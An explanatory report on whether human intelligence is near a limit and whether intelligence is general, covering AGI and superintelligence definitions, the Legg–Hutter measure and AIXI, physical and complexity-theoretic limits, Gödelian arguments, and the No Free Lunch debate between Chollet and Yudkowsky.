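# Is human intelligence a ceiling, and is intelligence general? The evidence and what it means for AI safety

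## The two questions and the terms they need

Debates about how far artificial intelligence (AI) can go often involve two questions. The first is whether minds can be much more capable than human ones, or whether human intelligence is already near a limit. The second is whether intelligence is a single general ability that a mind can apply to almost any task, or a collection of specialised abilities. People often treat these as one question because the systems that most excite or alarm them would be both far more capable than people and good at nearly everything.

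The two questions can have different answers, though. A chess engine can beat every grandmaster but cannot write a letter. *Shaping AI's Impact on Billions of Lives* (2024) rates AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's program for the board game Go, as superhuman at Go and not competent at anything else. We can also imagine a very general system that stays at human level. It could keep a firm's accounts, teach a class of ten-year-olds and pick up a new language, each only about as well as an ordinary adult.

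A popular scheme, "Levels of AGI" by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, rates breadth (narrow or general) separately from performance for this reason. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) summarizes the performance levels as "emerging" (roughly an unskilled person), "competent" (the 50th percentile of skilled adults), "expert" (the 90th), "virtuoso" (the 99th) and "superhuman" (better than everyone). The scheme's table, which *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces, rates AlphaGo as a narrow virtuoso, one level below the superhuman rating given above, so even numerical thresholds leave some room for judgment.

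### Where the questions come from

The statistician I. J. Good gave the question about limits its modern form. His *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) opens with the claim that human survival depends on the early construction of such a machine, which he defined as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Quotations often omit this condition, but flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* gives the original sentence in full.

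Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*), but no one did. His guess that the first one would contain vast artificial neural circuitry looks better, because all the leading AI systems now use neural networks.

Good's definition contains both questions. "However clever" specifies how far the machine must surpass people, and "all the intellectual activities" specifies how broad its abilities must be. The argument depends on that breadth because the machine has to be good at designing machines. If it outclassed people at everything else, it would not set off an intelligence explosion. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers notes that the argument takes two things for granted: that intelligence exists, and that we can say which of two systems has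 more of it. Not everyone grants this, and the AI researchers Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis have argued in public over whether any intelligence is general.

AI safety researchers care whether human intelligence is a ceiling because the answer affects whether people could still check and correct the systems they build. They care about generality because a system that excels at one skill gives its overseers much less to worry about than one that excels at all of them. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) attributes the danger to the combination of autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that AI tools can be extremely capable and still governable as long as they don't combine all three. Anyone who proposes limits on advanced AI, as OpenAI and others have, must also decide how intelligent and how general is too much.

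### Intelligence, human level and headroom

This report uses the definition of intelligence from Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007): an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They compared psychologists' definitions and kept the features that recurred: an individual acts in an environment, succeeds or fails at a goal, and has to learn along the way because it cannot know the environment fully in advance. They then formalized the definition as a mathematical measure, universal intelligence, which averages an agent's performance over all computable tasks and gives simpler tasks more weight.

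This definition concerns what a system achieves, however it does so. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares point out in *Isn’t there something special about humans that mere machines could never emulate?*, a companion page to their book on AI risk, that IBM's chess computer Deep Blue found its moves in a very different way from Garry Kasparov, the world champion it beat. They focus on whether a machine can predict and steer the world. Chalmers likewise measures intelligence by behaviour alone, setting aside whether a machine is conscious.

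"Intelligence" is still ambiguous because it has to cover both the ability to reach goals and the ability to learn new tasks, and a system can be strong in one and weak in the other. Legg and Hutter raise the question of whether a young child is as intelligent as an adult. The child learns quickly but knows little, so the answer depends on how much learning time the test allows. Similarly, a finished language model resembles the adult because most of its learning is behind it, while the procedure that produced the model is closer to the child.

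"Human level" means the performance of people on a task, and then everything depends on which people. Writers on AI use at least four reference groups:

- The median adult. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, propose testing a demographically representative sample of adults who have finished upper secondary school, on the same tasks and with the same instructions and tools as the AI system. They would then report what percentage of those people the system beats on each of ten faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition.
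- The expert, meaning someone with training in the task. The percentiles in "Levels of AGI" refer to skilled adults, so its "competent" level at, say, programming is presumably the median programmer, who is far better at it than the median adult.
- The best individual. This is Good's standard, and an awkward one to measure. As Burnell and colleagues note, it is hard to put error bars on the maximum of a sample, and no practical sample will include the full range of human ability.
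- The large organisation: a big company, or a whole research field.

A machine can pass one of these and fall far short of the next. The groups' abilities also change over time, since people with better textbooks and tools can do more than their grandparents could.

A ceiling is a level that no possible mind can pass by much. The word also has a weaker sense, a level that no machine of a given kind can pass by much, and the two are easy to confuse. Someone might think that far better minds are possible and still doubt that a system trained on human writing could become one. Headroom is the distance between human performance and the best possible performance on a particular task. Noughts and crosses has no headroom, because an attentive adult never loses and no mind could improve on that, while chess turned out to have a good deal.

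### Generality, AGI and superintelligence

Generality is the breadth of tasks that a system can do or learn to do, as distinct from how well it does any one of them. Specialisation is good performance on some tasks combined with poor performance on others, whether or not there is a trade-off between them. Breadth comes in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel criticised the "Levels of AGI" scheme for offering only "narrow" and "general", and proposed five grades based on how many kinds of task a system has mastered. Current AI systems tend to have a jagged profile, with abilities far above human level on some tasks and below it on others, so an average over tasks can hide large differences.

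Artificial general intelligence (AGI) has meant many things since Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997. Here it means a system at roughly the level of the median person on most cognitive tasks, a fairly modest definition taken from the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026). Because existing models already outdo people in many respects, Genewein and colleagues expect the first AGI to be superhuman at many things from the start. Others set a higher bar. Aguirre, for example, reserves "full" AGI for systems that match or exceed top human capability and also act with a high degree of independence. People can therefore agree about what current systems do and still disagree about whether AGI exists.

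Superintelligence, or ASI, is an AI system far above human level across nearly all cognitive tasks. Success in one domain does not count, which rules out AlphaGo and AlphaFold, the DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. Genewein and colleagues compare an ASI with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on a single problem for ten years, using the technology and accumulated knowledge of 2010. To qualify, a system must reliably do better than such a group on virtually any task, in perhaps a tenth of the time or less. The experts are limited to what existed in 2010 because people with unlimited time and tools could in principle match an ASI at anything by building one and asking it for the answer.

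That leaves a wide range between AGI and ASI. It would include a system at expert level in every field, and one that beat every living individual at everything but was outperformed by a large corporation. Older definitions of superintelligence set different thresholds. Bostrom's *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998) required only an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, while Chalmers required one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

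(Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, is an author of the 2007 definition of intelligence, of "Levels of AGI", of Burnell and colleagues' testing proposal and of *From AGI to ASI*. The four fit together well, but they are hardly independent.)

### Three ways to exceed people

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom separated three possible forms of superhuman ability. A speed superintelligence does what a typical human mind can do, only much faster, according to the definition that *Speed superintelligence* (Pablo) takes from the book. Bostrom's example is a digital emulation of a human brain. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan, 2024) reprints a passage in which an emulation running ten thousand times faster than a biological brain writes a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and one running a million times faster does a thousand years of intellectual work in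 a working day. A thousand years is about 8.8 million hours, which would take 8.8 hours at that speed.

A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. Companies are the closest thing today, as AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* observes, though Bostrom meant something far more powerful than any current human group. Software has advantages over people here. Genewein and colleagues point out that an operator can copy an AI system with everything it has learned, start and stop copies as needed, and pool what they learn separately. But the gain from adding more workers depends on whether the work can be divided. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, gives the example of finding a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed finds it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching at once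 finish only a bit sooner than one.

Pablo and Leo, in *Quality superintelligence*, define a quality superintelligence as one that is at least as fast as a human mind and qualitatively much more intelligent. It can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. Bostrom compares the gap between it and people to the gap between people and other animals.

Someone who denies that machines could far exceed people may have only one of the three forms of superintelligence in mind. A person who thinks human reasoning can already grasp anything graspable, for example, denies the quality form but could consistently accept the other two. Chalmers treats speed and intelligence as independent, so a sped-up brain emulation that Bostrom would call superintelligent is, for Chalmers, no more intelligent than the original. Bostrom thought the distinction between the three forms might matter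 less in the long run, because a system with any one form could eventually build systems with the others.

### How language models are trained

Much of the evidence on both questions comes from language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. A language model is a neural network, a very large set of numbers (the weights) that together turn an input into an output. In pretraining, the first stage of training, the network processes an enormous quantity of text, most of it written by people, and at each point assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss at that point is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that came next. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.11, and a probability of 0.25 gives about 1.39. The training program repeatedly adjusts the weights to lower the loss, over trillions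 of tokens. Pretraining loss is the model's average loss on text it was not trained on, and perplexity is e raised to that number. A loss of 1.39 therefore means a perplexity of about 4, the same as choosing among four equally likely tokens each time.

Pretraining produces a model that continues documents, so developers train it further to do what users ask, largely by reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, something scores the attempt, and the training program changes the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Many models also learn in this stage to write out long chains of reasoning before they answer, using more computation to get better results. The score can come from human raters, a second model that imitates those raters, or an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. The source of the score affects what the model can learn, because human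 raters can reward only what they recognise as good, while a proof checker accepts any valid proof, including one no person would have found.

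## Mathematical and physical limits on intelligence

The source of a training signal limits what one kind of machine can learn, but other limits apply to every possible mind. The most general one comes from Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence, which has a maximum. In that sense intelligence has a ceiling, but it is much harder to work out how far below it people are.

### The Legg–Hutter measure

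Legg and Hutter picture an agent and an environment that take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's universal intelligence is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} V_\mu^\pi$$

- π is the agent, meaning any rule for choosing the next action from everything that has happened so far.
- μ is one environment, a rule that fixes the probability of each observation and reward given the history. The goal is part of the environment, which determines what earns a reward.
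- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
- K is the environment's complexity: the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes it.

Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Legg and Hutter needed unequal weights because there are infinitely many environments, and they chose these weights to favour agents that use Occam's razor, which means preferring the simplest explanation that fits. For example, a person who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers but gives 58 next, which nobody would call the intelligent answer.

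Suppose that only three environments exist. In the first (2 bits), the agent has two buttons, and the left one always gives a reward. In the second (3 bits), the agent gets a reward whenever it presses a different button from the one it pressed before. The third is chess (10 bits, which is far too low but keeps the numbers readable). The weights are then 1/4, 1/8 and 1/1024. The scores below are invented, with 0.5 for pressing at random.

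| Agent | Left button | Alternation | Chess | Υ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.1875 |
| Chess specialist | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.1885 |
| Simple learner | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.2875 |
| Learner that remembers its last press | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3375 |
| Perfect | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.3760 |

Legg and Hutter rank similar agents in the same order, placing Deep Blue below a very simple learner. In the toy case, remembering one press adds about fifty times as much to the score as playing perfect chess. If chess had a more realistic complexity of, say, 1,000 bits, its weight would be around 10⁻³⁰¹.

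This makes the measure awkward for questions about headroom. Two agents could differ enormously at chess, surgery and particle physics and still score almost the same, because those tasks have so little weight. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure complexity. Changing the language alters K by at most a fixed number of bits, which Legg and Hutter expect to be small, but a ten-bit change alters the weight by a factor of about a thousand. Genewein and colleagues accept that the choice of language may matter in practice. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to decision-making in many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to weight them.

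Nobody can calculate a person's score, either. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) points out that a computer can only approach the measure's value in the limit, so the measure does not translate easily into a practical test.

### AIXI and the least data a learner needs

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter defined before he and Legg proposed the measure. AIXI starts by treating every computable environment as a hypothesis about where it is, and assigns simpler ones higher probabilities. After each observation it updates those probabilities by Bayes' rule. It then calculates the expected reward of every possible course of action across the remaining hypotheses and takes the first step of the best one.

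In the toy case, AIXI would start by assigning a probability of about 66% to the left-button environment, 33% to alternation and 0.3% to chess. If no chessboard appears, it presses left. A reward rules out alternation, where the first press is never rewarded, and no reward rules out the left-button environment, so AIXI can identify its environment after one press. It pressed left because that had the highest expected reward, not because anyone programmed it to explore. With infinitely many environments, the evidence rarely identifies the right one so quickly, and AIXI loses some reward while it learns. A specialist can therefore beat it in a particular environment, but no agent has a higher weighted average reward across all the environments.

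AIXI cannot run on any computer, because no program can calculate K. If one could, a slightly longer program could go through all strings in order and print the first one with a complexity above a million bits. But that program would be far shorter than a million bits, so the complexity of the string it printed would have to be below a million bits, which is a contradiction. Programs can approximate AIXI, and Genewein and colleagues note that some of them are guaranteed to improve with more computing power, but brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of it to make steady gains.

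AIXI also implies a limit on data efficiency, meaning a minimum amount of experience that a learner needs. In a simplified version of the argument, a predictor guesses each bit of a sequence generated by an unknown program. It gives each candidate program of length L a weight of 2⁻ᴸ (with programs encoded so that the weights sum to at most 1), and guesses the bit predicted by the programs with more total weight. Each wrong guess eliminates at least half of the remaining weight. The true program, of length K, is never eliminated, so the total never falls below 2⁻ᴷ, and the predictor makes at most K mistakes. If the true program is 100 bits long, the predictor makes at most 100 mistakes, however long the sequence is.

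No predictor can do well on every pattern. For any predictor, there is a sequence whose first 100 bits are all the opposite of its guesses, and a program only a little longer than 100 bits can print that sequence. Even an extremely intelligent system therefore needs evidence. Solomonoff induction, the method AIXI uses to predict, also applies to environments that involve chance, and makes the fewest mistakes on average over all computable environments.

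A fair comparison between people and AIXI would have to give AIXI the same background as people. Genewein and colleagues make this point about language models, which they say should be compared with a version of AIXI that has seen the same training data. The point applies equally to people. An adult who solves a puzzle from two examples also has decades of experience and whatever evolution built in, and no one knows how to count that in bits.

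### Chollet's argument that people are near the optimum

The AI researcher François Chollet thinks that people are already close to the limit on intelligence. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns experience into new skill, and *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) notes that he based his formal definition on algorithmic information theory, the field that K comes from. In a post quoted in Towell's *Intelligence is a Shape, Not a Scalar*, Chollet writes: "Intelligence is a conversion ratio, with an optimality bound." On this view, raising intelligence is like making a ball rounder, and once the ball is nearly spherical, further improvement is marginal. He grants that machines will have more speed, memory and recall, but thinks people can get most of these from external tools.

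The bound on mistakes supports half of Chollet's argument. An optimum exists for his kind of intelligence, and a learner already near it would have little left to gain. But his argument also requires people to be near that optimum, and there is little evidence that they are. Towell cites human scores of around 85% on ARC, a set of visual puzzles that Chollet designed to test how well someone infers a rule from a few examples. However, people wrote those puzzles for other people to solve, so the test can't reveal patterns that a better learner would find and every person would miss.

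Towell also objects that external tools don't make up for a small working memory. Someone can write 500 variables in a notebook but can still only think about roughly seven at a time, so they can't see a pattern that involves all of them together. Towell's example is AlphaFold's success with proteins, whose shapes depend on the interactions of very many parts at once. The objection seems right about tools, but it is weaker evidence about data efficiency, because AlphaFold learned from far more known structures than any biologist studies. Towell concedes that people are close to optimal in data efficiency, but argues, partly from the No Free Lunch theorem, that this is true only for the kinds of problem that people evolved to solve.

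Even if Chollet is right about data efficiency, he has ruled out only one way AI could exceed people. Bostrom's speed superintelligence learns no more from each example than a person does, but it works much faster.

### Energy, space and time

Genewein and colleagues list six kinds of limit that would apply even to a superintelligence, and several of them are physical. Because nothing travels faster than light, a signal in a processor that ticks three billion times a second cannot travel more than 10 centimetres per tick. In a mind spread around the Earth's surface, a signal would take at least 67 milliseconds to reach the far side. The Bekenstein bound caps the information that a region of space can hold with a given amount of energy. For an object with the size and mass of a human brain, the cap is about 2.6 × 10⁴² bits. The brain itself would hold only 10¹⁵ bits if each of its 100 trillion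 connections stored ten.

Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing information. Erasing a bit forces a memory that could be in either of two states into one. This lowers the memory's entropy, so heat must be released to the surroundings. The minimum is kT ln 2 per bit, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this is about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The brain uses about 20 watts, enough for about 7 × 10²¹ erasures a second at this minimum.

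In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?*, the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram gives round figures for the brain of 100 trillion connections, with perhaps 1% of neurons firing at any moment and each responding in a few milliseconds. These figures suggest a few hundred trillion signals a second, tens of millions of times fewer than the Landauer figure. So thermodynamics isn't what limits human thought to its present level.

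This doesn't mean that brains waste all but a ten-millionth of their energy, because sending a signal between neurons is different from erasing one bit. The signal has to cross a distance and stand out from random noise, and Landauer's figure doesn't include the energy needed for either. The calculation also doesn't show that anyone could build a device close to the limit. Landauer's principle sets no minimum energy for a computer that erases nothing, so it doesn't strictly cap the amount of computation per watt. Machines can also use far more than the brain's 20 watts. A one-gigawatt data centre draws as much power as 50 million brains.

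Time may be the most restrictive limit in practice. A medical trial that follows patients for five years can't finish sooner, unless someone can simulate the patients well enough to replace it. Building things also takes time and energy. A much more intelligent scientist could choose better experiments and learn more from each, but would still have to wait for the results.

### Problems that are hard for every solver

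Complexity theorists study how quickly the work needed to solve a problem grows as the problem gets bigger. A problem is in the class P if a program can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of its size n, such as n² or n³. It is in NP if a program can check a proposed solution that quickly. Most theorists believe, though no one has proved, that P ≠ NP, which would mean that some problems have solutions that are easy to check but, in the worst case, infeasible to find.

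AI systems proved several related limits in the autumn of 2026. One concerns the permanent of a matrix, which is the determinant with every minus sign changed to a plus. For a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. The determinant of a large n × n matrix is easy to compute, but the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent grows faster than any fixed power of n. Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of this, as the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson explains in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). The result is known as the VP ≠ VNP conjecture, and since the late 1970s theorists had treated it as an easier problem to solve before P ≠ NP.

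Another limit is on how fast matrices can be multiplied, and it applies directly to current AI because neural networks spend most of their computation on this operation. The schoolbook method takes about n³ steps, so doubling the size of the matrices means eight times the work. According to Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, OpenAI proved that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4, so doubling the size of very large matrices would take about 4.8 times the work at best. Aaronson had not expected any proof of an exponent above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. Quantum computers can't get around every such limit. An AI system proved a conjecture that Aaronson and Andris Ambainis posed in 2009, and Aaronson (2026) explains in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)* that this rules out dramatic quantum speed-ups for determining a yes-or-no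 property of a huge number of random bits.

*The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False* (Cook, 2026) reports that in October 2026 AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic refuted a supposed limit on computation. The hypothesis concerned a puzzle with n switches and a list of rules. Each rule names three switches and a position for each, and requires at least one of the three to be in its named position. The task is to determine whether all the rules can hold at once. Every extra switch doubles the number of combinations, and Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi conjectured in 1999 that no method could avoid exponential growth in solving time in the worst case. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that the refutation does not show that P equals NP. The refutation also doesn't yet help with real puzzles. *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old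 ETH Conjecture* (Voss, 2026) reports that Anthropic's algorithm beats brute force only above 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ switches. Nobody could write such a puzzle down, because the observable universe has only around 10⁸⁰ atoms.

Still, the episode shows why conjectured limits are less reliable than proved ones. The main evidence for the hypothesis was that nobody had found a faster method, which depended partly on the abilities of the people who looked.

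Ingenuity can still help, because most of these limits concern the worst case. Genewein and colleagues point out that approximate solutions often work well and take far less computation. Finding the lowest-energy shape of a protein is NP-hard even in some very simplified models, but AlphaFold predicts the shapes of many real proteins, which aren't the hardest cases a mathematician could construct.

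### Chaos and computational irreducibility

Some systems are hard to predict even for a mind that knows their laws perfectly. One example is the rule that replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with 4x(1 − x), applied repeatedly. An error in the starting number roughly doubles at each step, on average. To predict 100 steps ahead, a forecaster needs to know the starting number to about 100 binary digits, or about 30 decimal digits. Measuring it a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only ten steps.

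In a chaotic system, small measurement errors grow until they ruin the forecast, and intelligence can't recover information that the measurements didn't capture. If the errors in a weather forecast doubled every two days, instruments a thousand times as precise would add about 20 days to its range. A better mind could still extract more information from the same measurements, give more accurate probabilities, or find a plan that works whatever the weather. It could also intervene. A cyclist can't predict every wobble a minute ahead but stays upright by correcting each one as it comes.

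Wolfram describes a related limit, computational irreducibility. For many systems, the only general way to find out what they will do is to run their rules one step at a time. More computing speed shortens the wait, but greater intelligence doesn't let a computer skip steps. This matters most when the system is too big to simulate faster than it runs, which might be true of an economy full of other minds.

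Wolfram also argues that every irreducible system contains infinitely many "pockets of reducibility", regularities that allow a shortcut. Astronomers can predict an eclipse centuries ahead without following the Moon hour by hour. Brains survive by exploiting such pockets, and Wolfram sees science as the discovery of more of them. Human languages have about 30,000 common words each, whereas a current neural network can contain millions of concepts, most with no name in any language, though it is not clear how many of the unnamed ones are useful outside that network. Wolfram speculates that a bigger brain might hold more pockets at once and so model the world more precisely.

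According to Wolfram's Principle of Computational Equivalence, nearly all systems above a low threshold of complexity perform equally sophisticated computations, which would put brains, computers and perhaps the weather on a par. This does not support a ceiling near human level, because the equivalence concerns computation in general, with no fixed bound on time or memory. Wolfram excludes brains from this argument, since they have a fixed number of neurons and a working memory of five to seven items. A person with enough paper could in principle carry out every step of a large language model's calculation by hand, but producing one sentence would take far longer than a lifetime.

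### Gödel and the human mathematician

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. If one could, a programmer could use it to write a second program that did the opposite of whatever the first predicted it would do. Kurt Gödel had shown in 1931 that any consistent formal system (a set of axioms and rules that a program can apply) that includes basic arithmetic cannot prove some true sentence. His example, usually called G, amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence".

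The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that Gödel's incompleteness theorem shows minds are not machines, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and a sequel. A computer that proves theorems is equivalent to some formal system, so there is a sentence G that it can never prove. Lucas and Penrose argue that a human mathematician can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that G is true, and so can do something the computer can't. The same argument applies to any other computer.

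The usual reply is that Gödel's reasoning shows only that if the system is consistent, then G is true. The system can prove this conditional itself. To conclude that G is true, the mathematician has to know that the system is consistent, and Hilary Putnam objected in 1960 that people probably couldn't know this about a system complicated enough to match a human mind. Experts have been wrong about consistency even for short lists of axioms. Gottlob Frege spent years on a foundation for arithmetic, and in 1902 Bertrand Russell showed him a contradiction in it.

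People also make mistakes and change their minds, and so can machines. Gödel's theorem applies to a machine only if everything it ever asserts is consistent, and Turing remarked in the 1940s that no one should expect an intelligent machine to be infallible. C. H. Whiteley replied to Lucas with the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence". Everyone else can see that it is true, but Lucas can't say so without contradicting himself, and it would be odd to conclude from this that everyone else is more intelligent than he is.

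Most philosophers and logicians reject the argument. Penrose has defended it and, as Genewein and colleagues mention, proposed that consciousness may depend on undiscovered physics that no computer can simulate. Even if Penrose were right, human intelligence would be a ceiling only in the weaker sense. Digital computers could not match people, but an engineer who understood the new physics might build a machine that used it. It would also be hard to say what people could do in practice that computers could not, since AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades.

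### Where people stand relative to the limits

Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Role Model* (2008) contains two drawings of a scale of intelligence. The first is the familiar scale, with the village idiot at one end and Einstein at the other. The second extends it to include other possible minds, which puts the two men almost side by side because their brains have the same parts in the same arrangement. The second drawing isn't a measurement, and theory can't make it one, because no one can calculate universal intelligence for either man.

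The theoretical limits give human-level intelligence no special status. Landauer's limit depends on temperature, the Bekenstein bound depends on size and energy, the bound on mistakes depends on the complexity of the pattern, and the exponent for matrix multiplication depends only on algebra. None of them depends on how large a brain can fit through the birth canal. It would be a remarkable coincidence if the highest possible intelligence were the level that humans have reached.

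Even if a limit is far above human ability, getting closer to it may be of little use if each step takes vastly more resources than the last. Genewein and colleagues also caution that the known limits rarely settle whether a superintelligence could do a particular thing, such as cure ageing or simulate a whole human brain.

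## The theoretical dispute over whether any intelligence is general

The known limits allow minds far above human level, but they don't settle whether one mind could be that capable at many different things. Some prominent AI researchers think no intelligence is general, including human intelligence. The theoretical evidence they usually cite is the No Free Lunch theorem, which is true but implies much less about real minds than people often think.

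### The No Free Lunch theorem

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the version for search. Take a finite set of options, each with one of a finite number of possible costs. A problem is any assignment of costs to options, so ten options and two possible costs give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 problems. A search algorithm checks the cost of one option at a time, and uses what it has found so far to choose the next. The theorem is that for any two algorithms a₁ and a₂,

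$$\sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_1) = \sum_f P(d \mid f, m, a_2)$$

Here f is a problem, m is the number of different options checked, and d is the sequence of costs found. If all problems are equally likely, every algorithm has the same chance of finding any particular sequence of costs. It follows that all algorithms have the same average score, however the score depends on those costs. An algorithm that looks for low costs by heading towards high ones does as well as one that heads towards low ones. (The theorem ignores computing time and counts only the options checked.)

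Wolpert had already proved a similar result for learning, where an algorithm sees some labelled examples and predicts the labels of the rest. Suppose two learners have seen two sunny days and must predict the next two. One predicts more sun, and the other predicts a change. Their scores count only the unseen days, because a learner could get the first two right by memorising them.

| Weather on days 3 and 4 | Predicts sun, sun | Predicts rain, rain |
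|---|---|---|
| Sun, sun | 100% | 0% |
| Sun, rain | 50% | 50% |
| Rain, sun | 50% | 50% |
| Rain, rain | 0% | 100% |
| Average | 50% | 50% |

A cleverer learner couldn't do better, because any prediction for a given day is right in exactly two of the four rows. Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, gives a more surprising example. Scientists often choose between learning methods by cross-validation, in which they test each method on data it hasn't seen and keep the one that does best. Averaged over all possible problems, keeping the method that does worst on those tests works just as well.

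### Why regularities break the tie

The 50% averages give all four rows equal weight. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, object that under this assumption the sky would be just as likely to be green tomorrow as blue, even after a thousand years of blue skies. If weather instead tends to persist, and the four rows have probabilities of 50%, 20%, 20% and 10%, the learner that expects more sun averages 70% and the one that expects rain averages 30%.

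*Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (2016) also notes that equal weights make nearly every problem close to random noise. There are 2¹⁰⁰ ways to label 100 points "yes" or "no". Listing all the labels takes 100 bits, and fewer than one in a million of these labelings can be described in fewer than 80. The theorem therefore averages almost entirely over problems that contain nothing to learn.

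Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, give the exact condition for all search methods to perform equally well on average across a set of equally likely problems. Shuffling the values among the options of any problem in the set must always produce another problem in the set. They argue that the problems people face in practice are unlikely to meet this condition. For example, someone looking for the highest point in the Alps can walk uphill, because the ground next to a high point is usually high too. Shuffling the altitudes of every square metre would make walking uphill useless, but the result wouldn't be a possible mountain range.

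But knowing that the world has some regularities isn't enough to show that one learner will do better than the other. If the four rows had probabilities of 40%, 10%, 10% and 40%, the weather would have a pattern, but both learners would still average 50%. Wolpert stresses that an algorithm does well only if it suits the problems it's used on, and that a preference for simple explanations, like AIXI's, is an assumption about the world. That seems right, but everyone who learns from experience has to make that assumption in some form.

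*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) reduces the theorem to the claim that no learning algorithm that works from data alone is universal, because each one fails in some situation where another would succeed. This rules out a mind that is good at every possible problem, but leaves open whether one could be good at every problem anyone cares about.

### Chollet's 2017 essay and Yudkowsky's reply

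In his 2017 essay "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", Chollet drew the stronger conclusion from the theorem that there is no general intelligence, only specialised intelligence. Human intelligence, he wrote, is specialised in being human, and a newborn human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days. He also argued that intelligence depends on a body, an upbringing and a culture, so improving the brain alone wouldn't achieve much. If it did, he thought, people with exceptionally high IQs would have exceptional power over the world, and they don't.

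Yudkowsky answered Chollet's essay passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). His main example is Laplace's rule of succession, a simple method for predicting coin flips. After M heads and N tails, the rule assigns a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) to heads on the next flip. This probability starts at 1/2 and reaches 5/6 after four heads in a row.

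The table compares this rule with two predictors that never learn. It gives the expected loss per flip over 1,000 flips, using the same measure as pretraining loss, so lower is better.

| Predictor | Fair coin | 73% heads | 7% heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Always says 73% | 0.812 | 0.583 | 1.240 |
| Laplace's rule | 0.696 | 0.586 | 0.257 |

Laplace's rule does almost as well as the 73% specialist on the specialist's own coin, and far better on the other two. It does worse than a constant 50% prediction only on the fair coin, by 0.003 per flip. A person is more general still. On the repeating sequence HTTHTTHTT, Laplace's rule would converge on a one-third chance of heads for every flip, whereas a person would soon see the pattern and predict each flip correctly. Solomonoff induction could find any pattern that a short program can produce. Yudkowsky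 concludes that some learners are more general than others in a world with regularities, and that the extra generality can come with very little loss of performance.

Coins are an easy case, because Laplace's rule has only one number to estimate. A learner that considers many more kinds of pattern needs more data or computation to choose among them, so we can't infer from coins how much it would take to learn both surgery and tax law. But the example does show that the No Free Lunch theorem doesn't imply that general learning requires a lot of either.

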